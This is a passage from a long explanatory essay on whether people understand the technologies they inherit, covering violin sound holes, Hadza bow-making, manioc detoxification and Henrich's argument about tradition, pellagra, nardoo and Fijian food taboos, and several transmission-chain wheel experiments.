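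The test is less convincing for the older changes of shape. Nia and colleagues tracked the length of the sound hole's edge, which grew gradually over centuries. But a slip of the knife is unlikely to turn a circle into a semicircle, or add the small round ends of an f-hole. Makers probably cut those shapes on purpose, perhaps because they looked good, without expecting them to affect the sound.

It is also uncertain whether anyone chose violins for their power at this resonance. MIT's *Nicholas Makris*, a profile of the acoustics researcher who led the project, notes that air resonance is only a small part of a violin's range of sound. *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* points out that instruments of different shapes also differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell what each feature contributes. Players may have preferred certain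 violins for some other quality that happened to go with longer holes.

The makers do seem to have paid attention to pitch. By the model's formula, lengthening the holes by 30% would by itself have raised the resonance by about two semitones. But the makers also enlarged the violins' bodies, which lowered the resonance and kept it within a semitone of the usual pitches of the time. A maker with a good ear could have managed this by rejecting instruments that sounded wrong, without knowing that longer holes raise the pitch and larger bodies lower it.

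Makris told MIT that the violin makers must have been listening and must have known which instruments were better to copy. On whether they realized that the holes should be more slender, he said "we can't say". So we don't know whether they knew that the holes mattered, or which way to change them. They almost certainly didn't know the full mechanism. Even in the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Rayleigh could calculate the conductance of circles and ellipses, but not of an f-hole, and until recently people who discussed the pitch of the resonance usually talked about the area of the hole.

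Savart and Chanot redesigned the violin instead of copying it. Nia and colleagues describe them as scientists who weren't professional violin makers and who worked from their own preconceptions. The redesigned violins failed and, judging by the model, had sound holes no more efficient than those of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Two failures tell us little about how often deliberate redesign works, but they do suggest that a mistaken theory can be worse than none if the existing design is already good.

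Makris got into the subject because a well-known lute player asked him whether the carved rosette inside a lute's sound hole affects the sound. The rosette is one of the instrument's most conspicuous features, but even an expert player did not know whether it did anything. It turned out to make very little difference, since the air flows mostly around the outer edge of the hole.

### Hadza bows

Researchers can ask living makers what they know about their designs, as Jacob Harris and Brian Wood did in the Hadza interviews mentioned earlier. They spent several months with the Hadza, according to Arizona State University, and questioned 64 bow makers aged 15 to 77 from five camps. Some questions were about the bow's noise rather than the arrow's speed. Harris and Wood then worked with Robert Boyd to compare the answers with experimental and engineering research.

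Bow makers face trade-offs, because a change that improves one thing often makes something else worse. Raising the draw weight (the force needed to pull the string) makes the arrow faster but the bow harder to draw. The interviewers also asked about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow when nobody is pulling it. A rough formula shows how both affect speed:

energy stored ≈ ½ × draw weight × distance the string pushes the arrow

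An arrow's speed rises with the square root of the energy it receives, so raising the draw weight by 10% makes the same arrow about 5% faster. Raising the brace height shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow. If that distance falls from 55 cm to 50 cm, the arrow will be about 5% slower. An archer feels a heavier draw in his arms, but a shorter push is harder to notice, so he could shoot for years and learn that draw weight affects speed without learning that brace height does too.

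The Hadza bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. Harris said that causal knowledge seemed to be associated with certain key aspects of the technology. Some of the makers' design choices appeared to follow Hadza custom instead of aiming for the best performance. Yet their bows are powerful and versatile, and hunters use them to provide most of the meat the Hadza eat.

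Some men could have answered correctly by luck. If all 64 guessed among three answers, about 21 would be right, and rarely more than 29. If many more than that are right, they must know something. But a correct answer doesn't show how a man learned it. He may have worked it out from his own bows, or an uncle may have told him that stronger bows shoot faster.

Older men did not know more than younger ones. If bow makers learned how bows work mainly by experimenting throughout their lives, we would expect a 60-year-old to do better than a 20-year-old. The result suggests that they don't learn this way, but it is weaker evidence about learning in childhood. Hadza boys start making bows as young as three, so even the youngest man interviewed could have had 12 years of practice. Bow makers may do most of their learning from experience before they are 15.

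Harris and his colleagues also found no evidence that some men knew significantly more than others. Earlier researchers had reported that the Hadza recognize experts in skills such as arrow making. If a few experts had guided everyone else's bow making, we might expect them to stand out in the interviews. The Hadza language has only about 1,200 speakers, so the 64 bow makers interviewed are a considerable share of the adult men, but an expert could still have lived in another camp.

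The study was meant to help decide between two views of how technology improves. On the "cognitive niche" view, people must reason about causes to invent and refine things within a lifetime. On the "cultural niche" view, improvements accumulate over generations, and people need not understand them. Boyd concluded that complex technologies can evolve even when people only partly understand why they work.

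The interviews more directly support the slightly weaker claim that people can go on making and teaching a complex technology they only partly understand. We can't infer from them what the people who first developed the bow knew. Those people may have understood more than their descendants, who could copy a finished design and had less need to understand it, but they may equally have understood less.

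Both views can also be right about different features of the same bow, if its maker understands only some of them. A man who knows that a heavier draw makes a faster arrow can increase the draw weight on purpose, while keeping a brace height he learned from his father and has never thought about. Harris also argued against treating the two views as mutually exclusive.

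## Do people who remove poisons from food know what each step does?

A Hadza archer can feel how hard his bow is to draw, but people who remove poison from food may get no such signal, because some poisons take years to do harm. Henrich's main example is manioc, a starchy tropical root also known as cassava. He argues that people who make it safe trust tradition because they can't see what some of the steps are for. His critics think people have a simpler reason to follow those steps, which is that they make the food taste better.

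### How manioc releases cyanide

McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, describe manioc as a staple for over 750 million people, and as the only staple crop that can kill if cooks prepare it wrongly. Its cells store linamarin, a compound of sugar and cyanide. The cell walls hold an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) that can break linamarin apart. In an intact root the two stay separate. When an insect or a grater breaks the cells, they mix and two reactions follow:

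linamarin → sugar + acetone cyanohydrin

acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so cooks can wash it out or drive it off with heat. Grating a root releases the poison, which makes the food safer in the end.

Boiling a whole root is much less effective, because heat disables the enzyme before it has broken down the linamarin. Gut bacteria can release the cyanide after the meal. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling, steaming, baking or frying whole roots or chips usually leaves at least half the cyanide.

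That is good enough for "sweet" varieties, which contain less than 100 mg of cyanide per kilogram. "Bitter" varieties contain more, sometimes over 500 mg, and need a longer treatment. The Tukanoans, who live in the Colombian Amazon, mostly grow bitter ones. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, which reprints long extracts from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, gives their method:

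1. Scrape the roots.
2. Grate them.
3. Wash the pulp and separate it into fibre, starch and liquid.
4. Boil the liquid to make a drink.
5. Leave the fibre and starch to sit for two more days.
6. Bake the fibre and starch.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at successive stages and found that it fell at every one. McKey and colleagues cite her work to report that Amazonian methods typically remove 97–99% of it. For a very bitter root with 500 mg per kilogram, that leaves 5 to 15 mg from each kilogram of root, so people can eat three times as much cyanide when 97% is removed as when 99% is.

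*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports how much cyanide remained after each step in making Brazilian manioc flour. The roots started at 160 mg per kilogram, and the level fell to 149 mg after grinding, 68 mg after pressing out the liquid, and 5 mg after roasting. Pressing and roasting work well only because grinding has already broken the cells, so a cook who judged each step separately might wrongly conclude that grinding was nearly useless. For another kind of flour, in which the roots ferment in water, the level fell from 297 to 64 mg during the soak. Waiting can therefore remove a lot of cyanide, though soaking whole roots is not the same as leaving washed starch to sit.

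Leaving the pulp longer may not always help. *Konzo*, a medical review, reports that acetone cyanohydrin breaks down by itself when the food is warm or not very acidic. It is quite stable in gari, a sour West African manioc product, and disappears slowly even at the temperature of boiling water. Fermentation makes food sour, so it could slow this breakdown while the enzyme keeps producing acetone cyanohydrin. Predicting the best resting time would take a chemist, who would probably still want to measure it.

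### Henrich's argument from manioc

Henrich's argument can be laid out in seven steps:

1. Boiling bitter manioc removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate symptoms such as vomiting and diarrhoea.
2. Boiling leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre (a swollen neck), nerve damage or paralysis after years of eating it.
3. People can't easily trace these illnesses to manioc, because most of them have eaten it for years without apparent harm. Where the full method works, they hardly ever see the illnesses at all.
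4. So people can't learn from experience what the extra steps do for their health.
5. The full method is long and boring, and takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day.
6. The women use it anyway.
7. So they must be trusting what earlier generations handed down.

Henrich asks us to imagine a Tukanoan mother who trusts her own judgement instead. She decides that all this work is meant to remove the bitterness, finds a quicker way to do that, and has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family falls ill. Henrich concludes that natural selection has favoured people who trusted inherited practices, even over their own experience.

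The argument's first four steps are plausible, and doctors' experience with one of the illnesses, described below, supports the third. But the mother is imaginary, and the argument includes no interviews with Tukanoan women about their reasons. The conclusion also assumes that the extra processing steps bring no other benefit a cook would notice. If there is such a benefit, she has a reason to keep them other than health or faith.

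### The objection from taste

Mercier and Morin dispute that missing premise in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. They think the early, laborious steps are easy to explain because they remove most of the cyanide, which prevents both the bitter taste and violent sickness. Such a method takes generations to work out, but anyone who uses it can tell that it does something. The only puzzle is why people then leave the manioc to sit for days.

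They emailed Dufour to ask whether the wait affects the taste. She replied that waiting improves fermentation, which gives the bread "a more sourdough taste" and a more breadlike texture. The Tukanoans prefer that texture, and people often remarked on how well a particular woman's bread had turned out. Dufour also said that the last steps were "costly in time, but not effort". This weakens the fifth step of Henrich's argument, because most of the work goes into the stages with obvious benefits, and better bread is enough to explain the two-day wait.

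The objection is a little harder to assess because Mercier and Morin write as if the cooks boil the manioc and then let it rest, but in Henrich's description they boil only the liquid. The fibre and starch go straight from washing to resting. So it matters how much cyanide is still in them after washing, and whether anyone could taste it. If bread made without resting were noticeably bitter, the resting step would be as easy to understand as the others.

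Dufour's reply is good evidence that the Tukanoans notice what resting does to their bread, but weaker evidence about why they started doing it, as Mercier and Morin admit. Dufour was careful to call the preference cultural, and people everywhere tend to think their own food is the best. The Tukanoans might rest their manioc because everyone else does, and like the result because they grew up with it.

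Mercier and Morin propose giving people from various cultures bread made from rested and unrested manioc. If people who have never eaten manioc bread also prefer the rested kind, then its taste could have made resting manioc spread without conformity. If only the Tukanoans prefer it, the result would be harder to interpret, because a woman who has acquired the taste has a good reason to rest her manioc but would owe that taste to tradition.

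Henrich's discussion of chilli peppers makes this second possibility believable. Chillies cause pain, and babies and many adults dislike them. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that children in the Mexican highlands gradually came to enjoy them, without anyone forcing them, by reinterpreting the pain as pleasure or excitement. If people can learn to enjoy a food that hurts, they can also learn to enjoy sour bread. An acquired taste would let people keep a useful step without understanding it or taking it on faith. Whether the step would then be for taste or for safety is a separate question.

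### Other reasons to process manioc

The Tukanoans could avoid much of the work by growing sweet manioc. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, compared high- and low-cyanide varieties in ten Tukanoan gardens and one control garden, and found that the high-cyanide varieties yielded more. The most likely reason is that they resist insects or disease better. But Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, found that when women choose what to plant, the food they want to make matters most to them. They suggest that women can ignore yield today because earlier growers already selected varieties that yield enough.

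Women elsewhere give practical reasons for wanting the poison. McKey and colleagues describe research in Malawi in which farmers, especially women, preferred bitter manioc because it gave them a more secure food supply. Rodents and other pests leave it alone, and so do thieves, who would have to process the roots at once. Women also feel less obliged to share food that took them so much work to prepare. The researchers noted that the women saw neither the processing nor the toxin as a problem.

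Processing also lets people store manioc, whose roots spoil soon after harvest. The method may therefore have a different history from the one Henrich's argument suggests. McKey and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the first farmers grew sweet manioc, and grated and drained it to make flour or bread that would keep. This happened to remove cyanide too, so it no longer mattered if a plant was poisonous, and farmers could favour the hardier, higher-yielding plants, which tended to be bitter. If so, nobody had to discover how to make bitter manioc safe, by reasoning or by luck, because the method was already in use when the bitter varieties appeared. The hypothesis is attractive, but nobody can test it until geneticists work out how sweet and bitter varieties are related.

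It is also unclear how much the last steps protect the Tukanoans. Henrich credits processing for the absence of chronic cyanide poisoning in the Americas. McKey and colleagues agree that it is part of the explanation, but note that many African methods remove about as much cyanide, and that food on both continents still contains some. They suggest that diet may explain the difference. The body needs sulphur from protein to make cyanide less harmful, and Amazonian manioc eaters get plenty from fish. Fish also supplies iodine, which helps prevent goitre. The shortcut taken by Henrich's imaginary mother might therefore have done no harm if her family ate enough fish. McKey and colleagues found no South American studies that measured cyanide products in people's blood or urine, so nobody yet knows how much the fish contributes.

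### What African farmers know about the poison

Malawian farmers can predict which cassava roots need processing, though they don't know the chemistry of linamarin, the compound that makes the roots poisonous. They sort varieties into "bitter" and "cool" according to how dangerous they think the raw roots are, and they associate bitterness with danger. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* (Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and colleagues, 2004) reports tests of 492 roots, in which the more bitter roots tended to contain more of the compounds that release cyanide, so the farmers were right to rely on taste.

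Farmers elsewhere may know less and still eat safely. McKey and colleagues cite an estimate from a Nigerian survey that over 90% of farmers and 70% of food processors did not think of manioc or its products as toxic. Many people there make gari, using a process that removes cyanide better than most. This case is closer than the Tukanoan one to what Henrich has in mind, because these processors seem not to know that there is a poison to remove. They may follow the steps simply because they want gari, but we would still need to ask them what they think the steps are for.

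Some people process manioc for longer than safety seems to require. In the part of eastern Congo covered by *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, people usually processed it for 10 to 14 days. When researchers used this procedure on bitter roots that started at 200 parts per million of cyanide, the level became safe on the fourth day and was undetectable by the sixth. They tested only one or two roots of each variety, and others may be more poisonous. The extra days could provide a margin of safety, improve the flour, or be a passenger feature.

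### Konzo in Mozambique

Konzo is a permanent paralysis of the legs caused by eating too much cyanide and too little protein. It mainly affects children and women of childbearing age. The best-known epidemic struck Nampula province in northern Mozambique during a drought in 1981. The Ministry of Health counted 1,102 cases.

Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor then working in the district, later described what he found in a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Mercier and Morin's article. Manioc there needed three days of processing, and according to Rosling everyone had always known this, so no one had ever heard of anybody being poisoned. But the harvest was terrible that year and the government was paying record prices for processed manioc. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. McKey and colleagues report that people also dried manioc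 in the sun for less time.

The processing failed because the farmers were starving and couldn't wait for the drying. Henrich's argument warns about a different kind of failure, in which people decide that a step is pointless. *Famine Foods* explains that making such foods safe takes water, fuel, time and strength, and famine leaves people short of all four. McKey and colleagues likewise blame these epidemics mainly on farmers' lack of choice and only secondarily on lack of knowledge. Money can have the same effect as hunger. In Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), people shortened their processing after a new road to the capital made manioc the main cash crop.

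We also can't attribute all 1,102 cases to the shortcuts. Drought makes manioc itself more poisonous, and it kills other crops, so people eat more manioc and less protein. Researchers who later measured manioc flour in northern Mozambique found about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year, while the World Health Organization's limit is 10. In 1981 the coast escaped the worst of the epidemic, probably because people there ate fish.

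In reply to the comment, Mercier wrote that these sounded like acute symptoms, in which case people could easily have learned why raw manioc was dangerous. This is only partly right. Konzo comes on suddenly, but after weeks of eating badly processed manioc, and the victims had eaten manioc all their lives. It took a medical investigation of the epidemic to connect the paralysis with cyanide, which supports Henrich's claim that such illnesses are hard to trace. The farmers knew that the three days mattered (the second of the four kinds of knowledge distinguished earlier), but apparently didn't know that skipping them could paralyze someone's legs.

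### Maize and pellagra

Henrich groups manioc with maize and nardoo as foods that are safe only if people copy all the steps. The danger with maize is a vitamin deficiency rather than a poison, because the body can't absorb most of the niacin (vitamin B3) in untreated grain. People who live mainly on untreated maize can get pellagra, which causes rashes, diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally simmer the grain with mineral lime and leave it to soak, while cooks elsewhere in the Americas use wood ash. Both are alkaline, and alkali releases the niacin.

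Maize spread to Europe after Columbus without the alkali treatment. The physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in northern Spain in 1735, and the disease later became common in northern Italy. In the early twentieth century it affected about three million people in the United States, mostly in the South, and killed about 100,000. Many doctors suspected an infection or spoiled maize until Joseph Goldberger, of the US Public Health Service, traced the disease to diet.

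The cooks who used lime could not have been aiming at niacin, since nobody knew until 1937 that niacin prevents pellagra. They usually explain that lime loosens the tough skins, makes the grain easier to grind and helps the dough hold together for tortillas. This closely matches Mercier and Morin's account of manioc, in which processing had one benefit that cooks could see and another that came with it. The visible benefits may also explain why Europeans left the lime out, since they had mills that could grind dry maize, and porridge doesn't have to hold together.

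### Nardoo and the Burke and Wills expedition

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* says Henrich's book describes European explorers who starved in places full of food. Robert Burke and William Wills fit this pattern. In 1861, on their way back from crossing Australia, they ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then began gathering and grinding their own nardoo. Wills wrote in his diary that he relished it, but that it seemed to give him no nourishment. He and Burke died, while their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

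Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). One theory is that Yandruwandha cooks made the enzyme harmless with heat and water, and that the explorers skipped part of this preparation and died of thiamine deficiency. But the explorers were also exhausted and short of all other food, and King's hosts gave him fish as well as properly prepared nardoo, so his survival doesn't prove that the preparation saved him.

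We are even less certain what the Yandruwandha thought the steps were for. The story comes from explorers who shared little language with them and were in no condition to interview them. It shows that the explorers didn't know what mattered, but it is weak evidence of what the Yandruwandha knew.

### Fijian food taboos

In a 2010 study of villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, Joseph and Natalie Henrich asked people the reasons for their food taboos. Women there avoid certain sea animals, including sharks, moray eels and barracuda, while pregnant or breastfeeding. Large reef predators like these can carry ciguatera toxins, which start in microscopic algae and build up along the food chain. The Henrichs estimated that the taboos cut a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% while breastfeeding.

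The women agreed closely about what to avoid and when, but not about why. Many said they didn't know, and seemed to find the question odd. Others said it was the custom. Some thought that eating shark would give the baby rough skin, or that moray eel would give it smelly joints. Henrich suspected that the women made up many of these explanations on the spot because the interviewer seemed to expect a reason.

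This is the best evidence in the group for a useful practice without a shared understanding of it. Taste can't explain the taboos, since the women eat the same foods at other times. The taboos also don't look like the random accumulation of prohibitions described earlier, because they target the most toxic species, though the Henrichs found some that protect nobody. Women first learned the taboos from their families, then adjusted them by listening to women the village respected for their knowledge.

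Ciguatera makes adults ill within hours or days, so islanders can learn which fish are risky. A woman who says that shark gives babies rough skin may also know that it can make her sick. An interviewer could test this by asking her to rank fish by how often they poison people and checking whether she ranks the forbidden ones highest.

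## Does understanding grow as a technology improves in the laboratory?

Nobody tested the people who first made bows or processed manioc, so we can't tell whether they understood more as their methods got better. In a laboratory, researchers can watch a device improve and test how well everyone who works on it understands it. Three teams have done this with the same device, a wheel that rolls down a track, and they disagree about whether understanding grew.

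### How the wheel works

The wheel has four spokes at right angles and rolls down sloping rails on its axle. Each spoke carries a weight of about 100 grams that can sit at any of 12 positions, so the wheel can be set up in 12⁴ = 20,736 ways. A computer times it over about a metre, and the volunteers try to make it as fast as possible.

The wheel's speed depends on two variables. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to get the wheel spinning. The four weights contribute

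m × (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²)

where m is the mass of one weight and d₁ to d₄ are the weights' distances from the axle. In the original wheel the innermost position was 6.5 cm from the axle and the outermost about 37 cm, so moving a weight from one to the other multiplies its contribution by about 33. Wheels with their weights close to the axle spin up faster.

The other variable is the position of the centre of mass, or balance point. If all four weights are equally far out, the balance point is on the axle. On a wheel that rolls to the right, top and right-hand weights that start farther out than the others help to turn the wheel as they fall. But some lopsided wheels roll backwards or don't move at all, and moving any weight outward also raises the moment of inertia. One very good compromise is to keep three weights close to the axle and put the top one slightly farther out.

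### The Lille experiment

Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran the first version with students in Lille and published it in 2019. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes 14 chains of five students, with each student standing for a generation. Each student had five tries, and everyone except the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned more for fast wheels, both their own and the next student's, so they had a reason to pass on good designs.

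The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers.

After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing among the three answers would give an average of 3.3, so the students seemed to know something, but their scores did not rise along the chain. The estimated change was −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25. The upper end of that interval would mean a gain of one point over four handovers, so the results are good evidence against a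 large rise in understanding but not against a small one.

The students also tended to build wheels that were either balanced or had their centre of mass at the upper right, where it helps, so they weren't choosing their designs blindly. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin, a critic of Henrich's manioc argument, told Scientific American that the study was "flawlessly executed", but that an imperfect understanding of technology is still an understanding.

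In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what makes the wheel fast and passed it on. Speed rose no faster than in the chains without theories. One reason is that most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six got one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, 15 got one that covered only inertia, 17 only the centre of mass, and 18 neither.

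Even a true theory about one variable reduced students' understanding of the other. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about inertia, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Some students without a theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass. This suggests that the theories affected understanding by changing which wheels students tried.

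Understanding rose faster in the chains that passed on theories than in the others, by an estimated 0.44 points per generation (95% interval 0.03 to 0.81). The Lille team did not consider this substantial support for the idea that passing on theories helps. The evidence is weak, but it makes "understanding doesn't grow" too strong a summary of even the Lille results.

### The Lyon experiment

A group in Lyon led by the psychologist François Osiurak was writing an article on the importance of understanding in technology when the Lille results came out. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's account, says they admired the experiment but soon noticed a possible flaw in the test. Every question offered "no difference" as one of three answers, and it was always wrong.

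Students might reasonably have expected each answer to be right about equally often. They would then have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the questions, and could not have scored much above 6.7 out of 10. A score of 4.6 would mean that they got nearly 70% of the remaining questions right. But if they never chose "no difference", 4.6 would be slightly worse than tossing a coin. We therefore can't tell from the average score alone how much the students understood.

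It is less clear that the flaw could explain the flat scores. If students in every generation wasted a third of their answers, a real rise in understanding would look a third smaller but still show up. The flaw could hide the rise completely only if later students chose "no difference" more often than earlier ones.

The Lyon group built their own wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. This time understanding rose over the generations along with speed. The reviewers seem to have disputed many points, since their published exchanges with the authors run to 177 pages.

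If understanding and wheel speed rise together, we can't tell from that alone which caused which. People who understand the wheel better may build faster ones, but people later in a chain also start with better wheels and may learn more by studying and changing them.

In a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues gave people only partial or degraded information about their predecessors' work. The device improved anyway, understanding rose, and the solutions became more alike. They concluded that people were reconstructing good solutions by reasoning instead of copying them blindly. The improvement is decent evidence that people can build on earlier work without an exact copy of it. The convergence is weaker evidence of reasoning, because trial and error would also lead people to similar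 designs if only a few worked very well.

### The Gothenburg experiment

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg working in 18 chains of five, divided equally among three conditions. Everyone passed on wheels and a written theory. In one condition, an experimenter also asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In another, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change affected the results much.

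To measure understanding, Högberg and colleagues used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" answer, and scored each written theory from 0 to 4, with up to two points for each variable. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly. The theories improved by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.61), then got worse in the fifth. People in the fifth generation knew that nobody would read their theories, so they may not have tried as hard.

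People who built faster wheels tended to write better theories, but people who did well at either task were no better at comparing pairs of wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the comparison test, which came from the original experiment, was flawed because it asked volunteers who had practised building wheels to compare wheels that someone else had designed.

Another possible explanation is that the theories improved in much the same way as the wheels, by people keeping what they inherited and adding a little. Everyone after the first generation had read the previous person's theory, and someone can repeat a good sentence, or add a clause to it, without being able to use it to predict which of two wheels will win. A chain that passed on wheels but no theories would help to separate these explanations, if each person still wrote a theory at the end for the researchers to score.

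The Gothenburg team also compared their results with the earlier ones as they went along, and stopped recruiting when adding more people no longer changed the findings. This makes the strength of their evidence a little harder to judge than if they had fixed the number of volunteers in advance.

### Comparing the three versions

| | Lille | Lyon | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible wheel | 154 metres an hour | 230 metres an hour | 210 metres an hour |
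| Pay for fast wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Main test of understanding | 10 pairs, with "no difference" as an answer | 24 questions, without it | 10 pairs, without it, and a score for written theories |
| Speed over the generations | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Understanding over the generations | Flat in chains without theories | Rose | Rose slightly on the pairs; theories improved until the fourth generation |

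In all three versions, wheels got faster as people passed them on. Understanding probably tends to grow a little too, since the flat result came from the test with the questionable answer option. But the better tests don't show that this growth made the wheels faster. Högberg and colleagues note that in Lyon, people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even when they inherited nothing, while people who never worked with it understood it less well. Some of the growth in understanding may therefore be a by-product of practice.

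It is also hard to say how far this applies to bows or canoes. The volunteers set the weights by moving sliders on a screen, and some in Gothenburg were surprised that there was a real wheel in front of them. Each volunteer had a few tries, whereas a bow maker has years of hands-on practice. But a bow has many more variables than the wheel, where only two matter. The Lille team argued that this made their experiment a cautious one, because if people can't fully understand a simple device, they are even less likely to understand a complicated one.

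### Improvement when there is nothing to understand

To find out whether reasoning makes a device improve faster, researchers have to change how much reasoning can help. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, did this with 450 people in chains of five. They used three versions of the task:

- Some people saw a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
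- Others saw only four sliders, with no mention of a wheel, but each setting earned the same money as the matching wheel.
- The rest saw the same sliders, but the computer had shuffled the payments at random. A setting always earned the same amount within a chain, but there was no pattern to discover.

Earnings rose in all three versions. With shuffled payments they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, when the best setting paid 40 pence. People can therefore improve a design even when there is nothing to understand about it, since anyone who can see what two settings earned can repeat the better one. But these improvements soon become rare. If payments are random, the second new setting has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, and the 25th has a 1 in 25 chance of beating all the others.

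People earned about 11 pence more per try when there was a pattern, but much of this gain could have been accidental. Beginners liked to put the sliders in symmetrical positions, perhaps because they looked neat, and symmetrical wheels always roll. To remove this advantage, Saral and colleagues recruited another 450 people and changed the task. They made the right-hand weight twice as heavy and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll down the track.

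The advantage of having a pattern shrank to about 3.9 pence. Earnings with shuffled payments rose by about 1 penny per generation, so the pattern was worth roughly four generations of lucky finds. Most of the benefit came in the first three generations, and then earnings began to level off. The slowest wheels closely resemble wheels that don't roll at all, and people's idea of what worked was too rough to tell them apart.

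This is better evidence about the role of reasoning than the three earlier versions provided, because the researchers controlled whether there was anything to reason about. Improvement didn't require reasoning, but reasoning helped considerably, especially at the beginning.

### How inherited theories narrow the search

Engineers can also keep a poor design because they inherited it. In early aircraft gas turbines, they attached the blades at a point where heat spread into the disc that held them, so they had to make the disc from a steel that was heavy, expensive and less reliable than the alternatives. They solved this by moving the attachment point farther from the hot part of the blade, but it took them almost a decade.

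In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) used this example to introduce an experiment on whether false theories survive when people can test them. They went back to the real wheel and divided 200 people into five groups of 40. Before seeing any wheel roll, everyone chose a wheel and wrote a theory. Four groups then each read a different theory from an earlier volunteer, and the fifth read nothing. After five tries with exact feedback, everyone chose a final wheel for triple pay and wrote a theory again.

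The misleading theory was that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones. This ignores both of the variables that matter. The table shows how many people held each theory at the end:

| Theory | Held by people who had read it | Held by people who had read no theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (both variables) | 45% | 0% |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% |
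| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

The theories lasted even though they weren't easy to think of. Before seeing the wheel roll, only one of the 40 people in the group without a theory came up with the misleading one, and none came up with the correct one. Most people who read the misleading theory abandoned it, but 12 out of 40 still held it after five chances to find out that it was wrong, even though their score depended partly on getting the theory right.

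People who had read a theory tried about as many different wheels as those who had not, who averaged 4.75 in five tries. But they built different kinds of wheels. Those who had read the theory about the centre of mass built about four lopsided wheels for every balanced one, while those who had read the misleading theory built about twice as many balanced wheels as lopsided ones. Both groups rarely built the kind of wheel from which they would have learned what their theory left out.

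The misleading theory could also seem to work. People who had read it still improved their wheels, though perhaps more slowly than the group without a theory. Someone can follow the theory and make the wheel faster by moving all four weights inward, as long as the horizontal ones stay closest to the axle. They may then credit the theory with the improvement. A false belief can thus persist alongside changes that work, just as useless red paint can persist on a good hunter's arrows.

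A true theory didn't always help either. The correct theory and the inertia theory led to better final wheels, but the theory about the centre of mass did not. People who read it learned which way to move the weights but not how far, and they often moved the top and right-hand weights so far out that the wheel failed to complete its first turn.

Derex and colleagues think that false theories would last longer outside the laboratory, where results are usually noisier. This seems likely for someone working alone. But the volunteers couldn't talk to or watch each other, whereas a real maker might drop a bad theory after seeing a neighbour do well without it.

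### The dispute over technical reasoning

The wheel experiments, like the Hadza bow interviews, are part of the argument between the "cognitive niche" and "cultural niche" views. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud complain that most explanations of how technology improves focus on social abilities, such as teaching and imitation, and neglect technical reasoning. Technical reasoning is the ability to reason, often without words, about the physical properties of objects.

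Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, reply that they "never claimed that reasoning plays no role". They claimed that a technology can improve without its users coming to understand it better. They also think Osiurak and Reynaud overestimate what people can learn by examining a finished object. Laboratory objects are simple, and volunteers can study them undisturbed. Someone clever enough to work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskins would also need warm clothes and harpoons, and would not have time to work out how to make them all alone.

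This is strong evidence that people need to learn from each other, but much weaker evidence that they don't need to understand what they learn, because a teacher can explain what a part is for as well as how to make it. The same is true of an earlier experiment that Boyd described to Scientific American, in which people built virtual totem poles and learning from others helped more when the task was more complicated. The experiment compared people who had help with people who didn't, which is little evidence of what either group understood.

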